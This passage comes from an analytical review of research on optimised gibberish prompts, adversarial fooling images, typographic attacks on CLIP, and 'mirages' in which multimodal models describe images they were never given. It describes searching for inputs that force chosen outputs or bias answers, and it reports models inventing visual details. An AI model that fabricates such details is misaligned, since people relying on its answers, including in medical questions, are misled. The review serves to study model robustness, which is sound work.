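If the twin led to "yes" only 10% of the time, the divergence would be 1.36. The order of the two distributions affects the result. Swapping them in the first example gives 0.10 instead of 0.09.

A model can produce far too many responses to add up, so Melamed and McCabe estimated the divergence from n sampled responses d₁ to dₙ:

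KL ≈ (1/n) · Σ [ln P(dᵢ) − ln Q(dᵢ)]

Only Q depends on the twin. Making the sampled responses as probable as possible under Q therefore also minimises the estimated divergence.

For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same responses and asked for a prompt that could have produced them.

| Original prompt | GPT-4's suggestion | Divergence | Evil twin | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 |
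| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |

A divergence of 4.4 means that a typical response is e^4.4 ≈ 81 times less probable after the twin than after the original. For a response of 100 tokens, that is an average difference of only about 4.5% in the probability of each token.

The twins match the original prompt better than a fluent paraphrase does, but they are less mysterious than they look. The soil twin keeps "aerate soil" and "ways", and includes "két", which is Hungarian for "two". It resembles Millière's macaronic prompts, which join pieces of a word's translations, except that a program found the pieces.

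The search's result beat GPT-4's suggestion for 92% of 100 prompts when the search started from that suggestion, but for only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. Some of the readable words in the twins may therefore be left over from the suggestion.

Melamed and McCabe also removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens, keeping only those found in a collection of English text. The twins then had fewer strange characters and matched the originals about as well, which suggests that the strange characters carry no hidden meaning.

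### Twins in other models

If the twins depended on quirks of one model, they should fail in others. Melamed and McCabe gave other models 100 twins they had found with Vicuna-7B, and had GPT-4 rate whether each response answered the original prompt.

| Model | Faithful answer | Partial answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
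| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

Most of the twins worked in most models, and Gemini Pro gave more faithful answers than Vicuna, the model the program had optimised them for. This is much easier to explain if the twins contain real words and word pieces that all of these models know than if they exploit an accident in Vicuna. A person shown "aerate soil kar két waysierno" might also write about aerating soil. A useful control would keep only the readable words of each twin and replace everything else with random tokens.

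Within the Pythia family, whose models were all trained on the same data in the same order, twins found on larger models worked very well on smaller ones, but twins found on smaller models worked less well on larger ones.

Melamed and McCabe then shuffled the tokens of each original prompt and its twin to see which shuffle changed the model's output distribution more. In the Pythia models, shuffling had a larger effect on the original in nearly every pair. It did so in 97% of pairs in Phi-2 but only 25% in Mistral. For Vicuna, they report no significant difference, although in one of two conditions the confidence interval (29% to 48%) lies just below 50%. Twins therefore depend on word order less than ordinary language does in some models and more in others.

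### Which outputs a search can reach

Cherepanova and Zou set a stricter target, using a program to search for 20 tokens that would make a model produce one particular sentence exactly. They tested two sizes of Vicuna and two of Llama 2's chat version, using 200 sentences from each of several sources. The table shows how often the search succeeded.

| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | Business e-mails |
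|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Short target sentences were much easier to elicit. For targets of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time with Vicuna-7B and 71% with Llama 2 7B, but for targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20% and 10%, respectively. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly affects the first few tokens, after which the model's own text guides the rest. Longer prompts also helped, with the success rate for Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia sentences rising from 40% with 20-token prompts to 67% with 30-token prompts.

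Success also seemed to depend on how natural the target was for the model. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of m tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₘ is

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every token in a text a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8 on that text. The sources with lower average perplexity were easier targets, but there were only four sources, and Cherepanova and Zou found no clear trend for individual sentences. The search succeeded less than 3% of the time for random token strings, which is better evidence that it works mostly for texts the model is already fairly likely to write. Even a very large space of inputs therefore does not make every output easy to produce.

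The prompts often contained ordinary clues to the target sentence. On average, about two of the 20 tokens came from the target itself. Many prompts for Wikipedia sentences contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the targets, and some prompts for headlines contained "news" or "title". For a sentence about Hennepin Avenue in Minneapolis, the successful prompt included "wiki", "Road in" and "Minnesota".

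In one failure, the target text said that *Moskva* was an album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. The prompt included "Mosk", "Russian" and "Studio", and Vicuna-7B wrote that *Moskva* was an album by a Russian post-hardcore band called Glintshake. The prompt evidently contained enough information for the model to reproduce the topic and the type of sentence, but not the name of the band.

Gibberish sometimes worked better than a direct request. Llama 2 7B gave the tokens of the Wikipedia sentences an average probability of about 55% after gibberish, compared with 15% after an instruction to repeat the sentence. The instruction may have done worse because a chat model may begin its reply with a phrase like "Sure, here it is", which would make the first word of the target improbable. With Vicuna-7B, the instruction worked better, at 91% compared with 77% after gibberish.

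Most successful prompts were fragile. Removing or replacing one token made more than 70% of them fail, and changing two or more made over 90% fail. For Llama 2, removing the punctuation made 97% fail. The search may find prompts that happen to work only with their exact wording, but the test is also very strict, since one different word in the response counts as failure. An instruction to repeat a sentence would fail too if someone deleted a word from that sentence. Without the same test on readable prompts, the figures don't show how much of the fragility is specific to gibberish.

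### Filler, keywords and the last token

Melamed and McCabe expected only a few tokens in each twin to affect the model's output. To test this, they replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown token. This generally changed the output more for twins than for readable prompts, so they concluded that even the garbled tokens affect the output.

*Evil twins are not that evil* reaches a different conclusion. The researchers took passages of about 39 tokens from Wikipedia articles, had Pythia-6.9B continue them, and discarded continuations that the model seemed to have memorised. They then searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations, and analysed 208 of these prompts.

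They first deleted tokens one at a time, as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. The search had to fill ten positions even when fewer would have produced the same continuation, so some of the gibberish was only padding. Digits, punctuation and fragments of code made up 47% of the removed tokens but only 24% of those that remained.

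The last token was almost never removable. One prompt contains "critics" among several unrelated words and ends with an opening quotation mark, and the model continues with a sentence from a film review. Neighbouring tokens within the gibberish prompts hardly ever occurred together in Pythia's training data, but the last token and the first word of the continuation occurred together about as often as neighbouring tokens do in natural text.

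The researchers then tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. Just over three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The number of substitutes varied widely, with a mean of 303 and a median of 15. Tokens with many substitutes are filler, since the position has to be filled but almost any token will do. Those with few are more like keywords, and their substitutes tend to be related to them, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

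These figures explain much of the disagreement with Melamed and McCabe. If 303 of 10,000 substitutes work on average, a randomly chosen one fails about 97% of the time. An experiment that always uses the same substitute will therefore make nearly every token look essential, including filler.

Some replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt, "the largest city in Arizona" became "the largest city in Canada". But only about 3% of replacements changed a single word of the continuation. In 59% of those cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one. The same was true of the original token in 48% of them.

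But the prompts are more than lists of keywords. Shuffling all the tokens lowered BLEU to 0.03, and keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.06. BLEU measures overlap with the original continuation, from 0 to 1. Local order evidently matters, perhaps because shuffling separates pieces of the same word. Readable prompts scored even lower in the same two tests, at 0.02 and 0.03 respectively, which fits Melamed and McCabe's finding that word order matters more for readable prompts in Pythia.

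The researchers could also shorten more than 99% of the readable prompts, and removed 61% of their tokens on average. This is good evidence that some of the odd behaviour comes from how language models process any text. The readable prompts were about four times as long as the gibberish, though, so they had more tokens to spare. The results also varied between models. The researchers could shorten only 27% of the gibberish prompts for OLMo-7B-Instruct, compared with 86% for Pythia-12B.

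The researchers could partly tell which tokens mattered. Tokens they marked as important had a median of two substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. However, they could see the continuation when they marked the tokens, so this doesn't show that a person could predict the output from the gibberish alone.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang, three of the researchers on the original study, have since moved closer to this view. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), they removed tokens from twins found on 17 open models and on a small model they had trained on children's stories. One token usually had far more influence than the others. In the models without chat training, this token was most often a punctuation mark.

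In the story model, a twin for "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." consisted of 19 mostly unrelated words, including "Squeak" and "Bananas", and a full stop. Removing the full stop changed the output about six times as much as removing the most influential word, "Bee". A model trained only on children's stories will probably start another simple sentence by default after almost any full stop, so a twin may need little more than a full stop to match the original.

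A simple classifier could also distinguish the twins from readable prompts using only a few of the models' internal values, even though the outputs were similar. Surprisingly, Melamed and colleagues report that such classifiers performed near chance at telling readable prompts from randomly generated ones, although random prompts form a separate cluster on Cherepanova and Zou's map of internal vectors.

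### Text that a model can translate back

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that some unreadable strings have a meaning that many models can use. Their program started with the shuffled words of a sentence and some exclamation marks, then searched for a string that two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, were most likely to translate back into the original sentence.

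They tested these strings by asking questions in plain English about the hidden content. Some questions concerned made-up facts about things that don't exist, so the models could not answer from memory. Others came from 100 easy arithmetic problems. The table gives the results for five models that were not used in the search, and also lists GPT-4o, one of the five, separately.

| Questions | Models | Original text | Shuffled words | Optimised text |
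|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts | Average of five | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Made-up facts | GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% |
| Arithmetic | Average of five | 88% | 27% | 54% |
| Arithmetic | GPT-4o | 95% | 25% | 53% |

The shuffled words are a control that shows how well a model performs with the original vocabulary in the wrong order. Models performed much better with the optimised text, so the search added something useful, perhaps a better order or clues about how the words belong together. Duan and colleagues also found that models relied more on tokens from the original text than on the surrounding noise.

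But the optimised text keeps much of the original content. One problem says that Carly collected seven starfish with five arms each and one with 14, and the optimised version still contains "7", "5", "14", "starfish", "collected", "Each" and "arms". A person might also work out that the total is 7 × 5 + 14 = 49, but the study didn't test this on people.

Duan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Performance was significantly worse when they excluded the original tokens from the search. This result matters most for the dispute because it suggests that models recover the content largely from real words in the noise, which agrees with *Evil twins are not that evil*.

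They also took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, replaced the instructions with optimised versions, kept the answers readable, and fine-tuned three models on the pairs. In a direct comparison, these models' responses beat those of models trained on readable instructions about half the time. The two kinds of training also gave similar results on another set of benchmarks.

| Instructions used in training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
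|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Optimised | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Empty | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

Training with empty instructions shows how much a model can learn from the answers alone. The two smaller models trained this way scored within about four points of the same models trained on readable instructions. Only Llama 3 70B had a large gap, and the optimised instructions closed most of it. The results do not include training on shuffled instructions, which would have shown whether the optimisation itself was necessary.

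### System prompts selected for their scores

A search can also aim for higher benchmark scores rather than a particular text. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts, the general instructions a model receives before a user's question. A language model wrote the candidates, which had to be unrelated to the questions. For example, a prompt for maths problems could describe a mysterious ritual but not mention numbers or calculation.

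The program tested 24 candidate prompts on training questions, kept the best five, and had the language model write 24 variations on them. It repeated this for three rounds. Since the best of many prompts scores well partly by luck, Batorski and colleagues chose the final prompt on separate validation questions and then measured its accuracy on test questions that the search had never used.

The selected prompts kept their advantage on the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, averaging 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for PromptWizard, a program that optimises readable instructions for each task. The best general-purpose prompt, which nobody had tuned to a benchmark, averaged 60.1%. On the other three models, the selected prompts came within about one point of the best alternative but did not beat it.

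The results on held-out questions rule out luck in the search as the main explanation for the largest model's gain, but they don't show that the irrelevant content caused it. With general-purpose prompts, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 47% to 83% of the school-level maths problems in GSM8K, which is surprisingly low for a 2026 model of that size. Many of its answers may have been incomplete or in a form that the scoring program could not read. The unrelated prompts also included instructions to answer directly and to write the last line in a particular way, which could account for much of the improvement.

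The transfer results fit this explanation. OLMo-3-7B scored only 14% on GSM8K with a prompt selected for medical questions, compared with 90% with the prompt selected for GSM8K. The medical prompt probably leads the model to end its answer with an option letter, which would be wrong for nearly every maths problem.

Batorski and colleagues conclude that the prompts transfer poorly between models as well, but their figures are less clear. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B scored 36.5% with the prompt selected for OLMo-3-7B and 38.7% with the prompt selected for Llama, so its low score mostly reflects the smaller model's ability. Qwen3.5-0.8B lost much more, scoring 37.8% with OLMo's prompt and 53.2% with its own. In a related test, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that system prompts optimised for one of 11 models lowered the accuracy of the others by an average of 1.4%.

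To find out whether the prompts had to be readable, Batorski and colleagues also generated prompts in which 65% to 90% of the tokens were meaningless. They tested these only on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each.

| Model | Best general-purpose prompt | Unrelated but readable prompt | Mostly gibberish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% |
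| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |

The paper's own comparison gives lower figures for the general-purpose prompts of Llama (28.9%) and OLMo (25.6%). It calls these the best general-purpose prompts, but its main results include better ones, which the table uses. With the table's higher figures, gibberish clearly helped only Qwen3.5-27B. The single-run scores are multiples of 1/90, so the test probably had 90 questions. The 14-point gain would then be just under two standard errors if the two scores were independent.

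Batorski and colleagues take the result as proof that structural constraints alone can change a model's behaviour. However, the gibberish prompts still contained up to about 20 ordinary English words and a rule for the answer's format. A test with only those English instructions would show whether the gibberish contributed anything.

Gibberish was much less effective at making a model always choose option A. Qwen3.5-27B chose it 57% of the time with gibberish, 92% with a direct instruction and 99.7% with a readable but supposedly unrelated prompt. But Batorski and colleagues had told the generator to hint at the first option, with phrases such as "the initial path is the only path". The readable prompts therefore conveyed the instruction indirectly through their ordinary meaning.

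## Meaningless images, and nonsense words written in images

Researchers searched for meaningless images with a chosen effect on a model several years before they searched for optimised gibberish text. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) looked for images that people could not recognise but that an image classifier would label with high confidence.

### Images that fool a classifier

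Their main target was a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "starfish" and "remote control". The search imitated evolution. A program kept the best picture found so far for each category, randomly altered copies of these pictures, and replaced a category's picture whenever the network gave an altered copy a higher confidence score for that category.

When the program altered pixels one by one, the results looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across categories was about 22%, although the images for 45 categories reached at least 99%. A second version of the program drew smooth, repeating patterns, and the median confidence for its images reached about 88% after 5,000 rounds.

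Some of the patterned pictures make sense once one knows the label. The picture for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of button-like shapes. The classifier only has to separate baseballs from 999 other categories, so stitching may be enough even without a ball. The static is harder to explain this way because it has no visible features of the category.

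The original network had no category for pictures that show nothing. Nguyen and colleagues then retrained it with the fooling images in a separate category. When they repeated the search on the retrained network, its median confidence in the patterned images was 12%, down from about 88%.

### What people see in the same images

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether the fooling images were as meaningless to people as they seemed. They showed participants 48 of the patterned images, each with the classifier's label and a label from a different image in the set. The participants had to guess which label a machine had chosen.

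They picked the classifier's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did so more often than chance. If a participant knew the answer in a share k of the trials and guessed in the rest, then

k + (1 − k) / 2 = 0.74

which gives k = 0.48. On this simple account, people could link the picture to the label about half the time. They could also do it by elimination, since a grid of buttons fits "remote control" better than "bagel" even if it doesn't look much like a remote control. Zhou and Firestone made the task harder by offering all 48 labels, and most participants still did better than chance, although guessing would now be right only 2% of the time.

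Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data and ran new experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found that agreement between people and classifiers was much weaker and more variable than the original study suggested. It depended on which images and labels the researchers chose, and some methods of making the images produced no agreement. People and classifiers therefore respond to some of the same features, such as the stitching and the buttons, but a classifier can also respond to features that people don't notice.

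Feather, Leclerc, Mądry and McDermott (2023) looked for the opposite difference, features that people need but a model ignores. Their *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* starts from a natural picture x and a picture of noise x′. With f for the values in one layer of the model, a program adjusts the noise to make

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖

as small as possible. The result is a metamer, an image that the model represents in nearly the same way as the original at that layer.

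Metamers exist because a layer discards information. Suppose a layer only added two pixel values together. The pictures (3, 1) and (0, 4) would both give 4, and no later layer could tell them apart.

Feather and colleagues had people sort the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. People could usually recognise metamers from early layers but not most of those from late layers, although the model still put them in the same category as the originals. Other models often failed to recognise them too, which means that much of what a model ignores is specific to that model. Training on deliberately altered pictures made the metamers easier for people to recognise but did not remove the difference between people and models.

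The two methods reveal different mismatches between the features that models and people use. A fooling image contains features that the classifier treats as evidence for "baseball" but people may not, while a metamer has lost features that people need to see a baseball, without changing the model's response. As with optimised gibberish in text, neither result implies that a random example has a stable meaning to a model.

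### Descriptions of pictures that were never there

Multimodal language models, which accept pictures along with text, can write that a picture shows nothing or is missing instead of picking a label. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 200 questions about pictures in 20 subject areas, with no pictures supplied. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"

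The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time without mentioning that there was no picture. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. Adding instructions like those researchers use in benchmarks raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The invented details included number plates, expiry dates and brain nodules.

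They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease far more often, including heart attacks and melanoma. Unlike an image generator that keeps drawing the same woman, Gemini has a default response that depends on the question. A missing electrocardiogram and a missing photograph of skin lead to different diseases.

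The fracture question presupposes a fracture, so a model that accepts the premise only has to choose a plausible type. The questions about missing medical images did not name a disease, so the bias toward diseases in the answers is more informative. This bias may reflect training data, since people probably publish and discuss medical images more often when they show something wrong.

### Answers from the question alone

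A model can answer a question about an image correctly without being given the image. Asadi and colleagues ran several models on standard benchmarks with and without the images. The table gives accuracies for three of the benchmarks. The accuracies without images were calculated from the number of questions each model answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
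| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% |

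Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images exceeded the additional accuracy from images in every case they tested. In these counts, however, Gemini 3 Pro is an exception on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, its accuracy was 32.1% without images, and the images added 36.7 points. Chance also explains part of every score. The first two benchmarks offer five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. All the models did better than that, but comparing their scores with zero rather than with chance makes the text look more informative than it is.

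To find questions that require the picture, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without it. This left about a quarter of each benchmark. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of the questions, even if the text contained no clues. The filter removed 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of MedXpertQA, so lucky guesses could account for well over half of the removals.

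The filtered version of MicroVQA included only questions that GPT-5.1 had got wrong without the images. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 answered only 15.4% of these questions correctly. This is below chance, which suggests that it often repeated its earlier wrong answer even when it could see the image.

Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than ten points on average. Training on more than half a million questions from the same benchmark gave it an advantage, but the result is still strong evidence that many of the answers can be inferred from the wording of the questions.

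In another test, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. They infer that a model acting as if it had a picture uses cues that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but the extra instruction could also have changed how long the model reasoned or how readily it committed to an answer.

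### How training could produce a mirage

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the picture. With Q for the question, V for the picture and A for the answer, the best model that ignores pictures has a higher training loss than the best model that uses them by exactly

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

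where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose that the correct answer to "What colour is the banana?" is "yellow" 95% of the time and "green" otherwise, and that the picture always settles it. The difference in loss is then

−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20

If the two colours were equally common, it would be 0.69. The more predictable the answers are, the less a model gains from looking.

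Ordinary training examples also never include a missing or unrelated picture, so nothing in the loss determines what a model should do with one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model behaves as if it averaged over the pictures that usually accompany the question:

P(a | q, no picture) = Σ P(a | q, v) · P(v | q), over likely pictures v

If 70% of the X-rays that come with a question about pneumonia show pneumonia, the model will tend to answer that it sees pneumonia. This fits the diseases in Gemini's answers, but the researchers assumed it rather than observing it inside a model.

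Their test presented each of 1,000 questions with four different pictures: the right one, a completely black one, a wrong one of the same general kind, and a wrong one from another field. A second language model judged each response using a caption of the picture that the tested model had received. A response didn't count as a mirage if it pointed out the problem or described what an unrelated picture really showed.

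Ten models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, answered as if they had the right evidence in 45% to 88% of cases with a black or wrong picture. Ahmed and colleagues then trained the models with examples of all three kinds, in which the correct response was to decline. The rate fell to between 3% and 18%, and mirages for black pictures disappeared. The remaining errors were mostly on wrong pictures of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. Those cases were also hard to judge, since two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 for black pictures.

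As a side effect of the training, one of the models declined to answer between 3.5% and 25% of questions that came with the right picture, across four runs. The improvement came from examples with black pictures and wrong pictures, not from general training in refusing questions. This method resembles the early work on fooling images, where retraining gave the classifier a way to reject a picture.

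### Telling a guess from a response to the pixels

A missing picture and a black one are different inputs. If the picture is missing, the model has only the question. A black picture has pixels, and "the image is completely black" would be an accurate description of it. Comparing several pictures with the same question shows whether the pixels affect the answer. Ahmed and colleagues define a measure of this for a picture v and an answer a:

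advantage = ln P(a | q, v) − ln P(a | q, black picture)

If a model answers "pneumonia" with a probability of 0.60 for an X-ray and 0.50 for a black picture, the advantage is only 0.18, and most of the answer comes from the question. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, the advantage is 2.20. The same measure would work for television static, which none of these three recent studies tested. A model that reports a fracture in both static and a black picture is getting its answer from the question. If it reports a fracture only for one particular piece of static, it is responding to the pixels, as Nguyen's classifier did.

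Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that mirages have two causes: either the model answers from the text alone, or it forms a false internal representation of a picture and answers from that. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal values of two open models to tell mirage-like responses from others. On pairs of responses to reworded versions of the same radiology question, linear probes on one set of internal values were right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was lower on benchmarks whose text gives away more of the answer, which is their main reason for suspecting two causes.

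This is weak evidence for internal pictures. All the values came from runs in which the model received a picture. A response counted as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture. That label would also cover a model that guesses "yes" without an X-ray and then correctly answers "yes" from the X-ray. Ben-Levi and colleagues also found no detectable signal in the vision encoder or in the layers that connect it to the language model. They describe the two causes as a hypothesis and leave the causal test to later work.

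### Nonsense words written on photographs

A picture can also contain nonsense text. CLIP learned from pictures that often include writing, and its image encoder can partly read. If someone writes "dog" across a photograph of a chair, CLIP may classify the photograph as a dog. In *Language-Biased Image Classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) printed 150 different words in red on each of 274 photographs. They measured the label switching rate, which is the share of photographs whose classification changes when the word appears.

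The rate was 93% for broad categories such as "animal" and 74% for narrower ones such as "dog" when the written word was one of the labels CLIP could choose. The rates were 41% and 28% when the word came from the other category level, so that CLIP could not choose it.

In a smaller test, the researchers compared "animal" with two pseudowords that Wuggy had derived from it and with one random string.

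| Text on the photograph | Photographs that changed label | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 158 of 274 | 57.66% |
| alipil | 78 of 274 | 28.46% |
| atipol | 73 of 274 | 26.64% |
| mzwxnmsczp | 50 of 274 | 18.25% |

Real words clearly have more effect than these strings. But even the random string, which has no meaning, changed almost one label in five. Any lettering covers part of the object and adds red shapes to the picture, and some of the pseudowords' effect must come from this. If the random string is a fair baseline, only eight to ten percentage points of their effect remain to be explained.

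Those points could come from the pseudowords' resemblance to "animal", their closer resemblance to words in general, or their length, since the random string has four more letters. Three nonsense strings are too few to tell which. Lemesle and colleagues also don't report which labels CLIP switched to. If "alipil" made CLIP choose animals more often than "mzwxnmsczp" did, that would be evidence that the pseudoword takes on meaning from a real word. Switches to unrelated labels would suggest that it only disrupts classification.

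### Why CLIP names the ink but also picks "zarp"

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, adapted the Stroop test, in which people see a colour word printed in another colour and must name the ink colour. They showed CLIP pictures of ten colour words, each in ten ink colours, and had it choose the best match from ten descriptions such as "The text is written in red color." When the word didn't match the ink, CLIP chose the correct ink colour in only 18 of 90 pictures.

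With pseudowords such as "GRIV" and "GREL", CLIP did much better. Teker and colleagues sorted its answers to 500 pictures into four groups.

| CLIP's answer | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The ink colour | 389 | 77.8% |
| The ink colour, which the pseudoword also resembled | 49 | 9.8% |
| A colour that the pseudoword resembled, but not the ink | 28 | 5.6% |
| Another wrong colour | 34 | 6.8% |

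Counting the first two groups together, CLIP named the ink in about 88% of the pictures. This might suggest that CLIP ignores meaningless writing.

But Teker and colleagues then printed "zarp" in each of the ten colours and added it to the colours CLIP could choose from. CLIP chose "zarp" every time instead of the ink colour, so it had evidently processed the letters even though they meant nothing.

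Both results make sense if CLIP's image embedding includes the spelling of the text and, less strongly, the colour of the ink. CLIP picks the label closest to this embedding. A simplified example with invented numbers treats the similarity as the sum of a letter match and an ink match.

| Picture | Label | Letters | Ink | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "GREEN" in red ink | green | 0.10 | 0 | **0.10** |
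| | red | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| "GRIV" in red ink | green | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| | red | 0 | 0.03 | **0.03** |
| "ZARP" in red ink | zarp | 0.10 | 0 | **0.10** |
| | red | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

No label matches the letters of "GRIV" well, so the ink determines CLIP's choice, whereas one label matches "ZARP" exactly and CLIP chooses it. CLIP can process the letters the same way in both cases, with only the list of labels changed. A test that offers no label matching a pseudoword's spelling can therefore make CLIP appear not to detect the pseudoword.

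Other results in the study support this account. When Teker and colleagues gave the letters the same colour as the background, CLIP always chose the colour. They also edited CLIP's image embeddings by subtracting the typical vector for one word and adding the one for another. Every edited embedding was then closer to the new word's description than to the old one's, but the same procedure for ink colours worked only 37% of the time. The vectors for words were about twice as long as those for ink colours.

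Pieces of real words had some effect too. Of CLIP's 62 wrong answers, 28 named the colour that the pseudoword resembled, such as "green" for "GRIV". If the errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong colours, about seven would have done so. This comparison is rough because CLIP may favour some colours in general, but the result is consistent with "GR" counting slightly towards "green".

Teker and colleagues write that CLIP treats "zarp" as a valid colour category. A simpler explanation is that CLIP matches the spelling in the picture to the same spelling in the label, which requires no colour category. However, they tested only one string. A useful control would print "zarp" in the picture but offer a different pseudoword, such as "blick", as the label. If CLIP chose "blick" as well, it would be matching nonsense words with each other even when their spellings differ.

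SigLIP-2, a later model of the same general type, also depended less on the writing when it was nonsense. It scored a description of the ink higher than a description of the word in 67% of the pseudoword pictures, and lower in 28%. These figures come from scoring the two kinds of description against each other, so they are not comparable with CLIP's 88%.

### Written words in models trained only on images

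CLIP could have learned what written words mean from the captions it was trained on. Gjølbye and colleagues tested whether vision models can learn this without captions. They used the DINOv3 models, which learned from images alone, although some of those images contained writing. They drew 1,481 real words and names on photographs and checked which words and names had similar vectors.

In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60% of countries had their capital among their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 55% for a version of CLIP and about 2% for an untrained model. For synonyms, the rates were much lower, at 6% and 10%. The written names of objects also had vectors similar to those of photographs of the same objects. In one of the two models, photographs of the right object ranked first among 1,000 classes for more than half of the names. The models could have learned these associations from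 pictures in which objects appear next to their names, or in which words appear together.

The researchers never checked which words were closest to a pseudoword such as "GRIV", so their results don't show whether a DINOv3 model gives it anything like a meaning. The study's vocabulary included 80 pseudowords, but only as wrong answers that could appear among a real word's neighbours and as part of the average that the researchers subtracted from every vector.

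The results for real words suggest that a pseudoword's nearest neighbours would probably be words that look like it. In the larger of the two models, the nearest neighbour of "petrol" was "patrol", just ahead of "gasoline". When the researchers compared a word's synonym with another word that differed from it by one letter, the synonym was closer in only 14 of 150 cases in one model and 17 in the other. A test for borrowed meaning could use misspelled brand names such as "ferrary" and check whether they are closer to the names of other car makers than words that look equally similar to those names are.

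Gjølbye and colleagues' results also complicate the conclusion of Lemesle and colleagues' 2022 study that CLIP represents written words separately from pictured objects. In that study, a written word disrupted the classification of a photograph about equally whether or not its meaning was related to the object, and adding the word "animal" did not make photographs specifically resemble animals. Gjølbye and colleagues subtracted the response to scrambled lettering and the response shared by all the names. The right object was then among CLIP's ten closest classes for 85.5% of the names. The connection between written words and objects may have been too small to see in the earlier study, where most of the change came from the presence of any writing.
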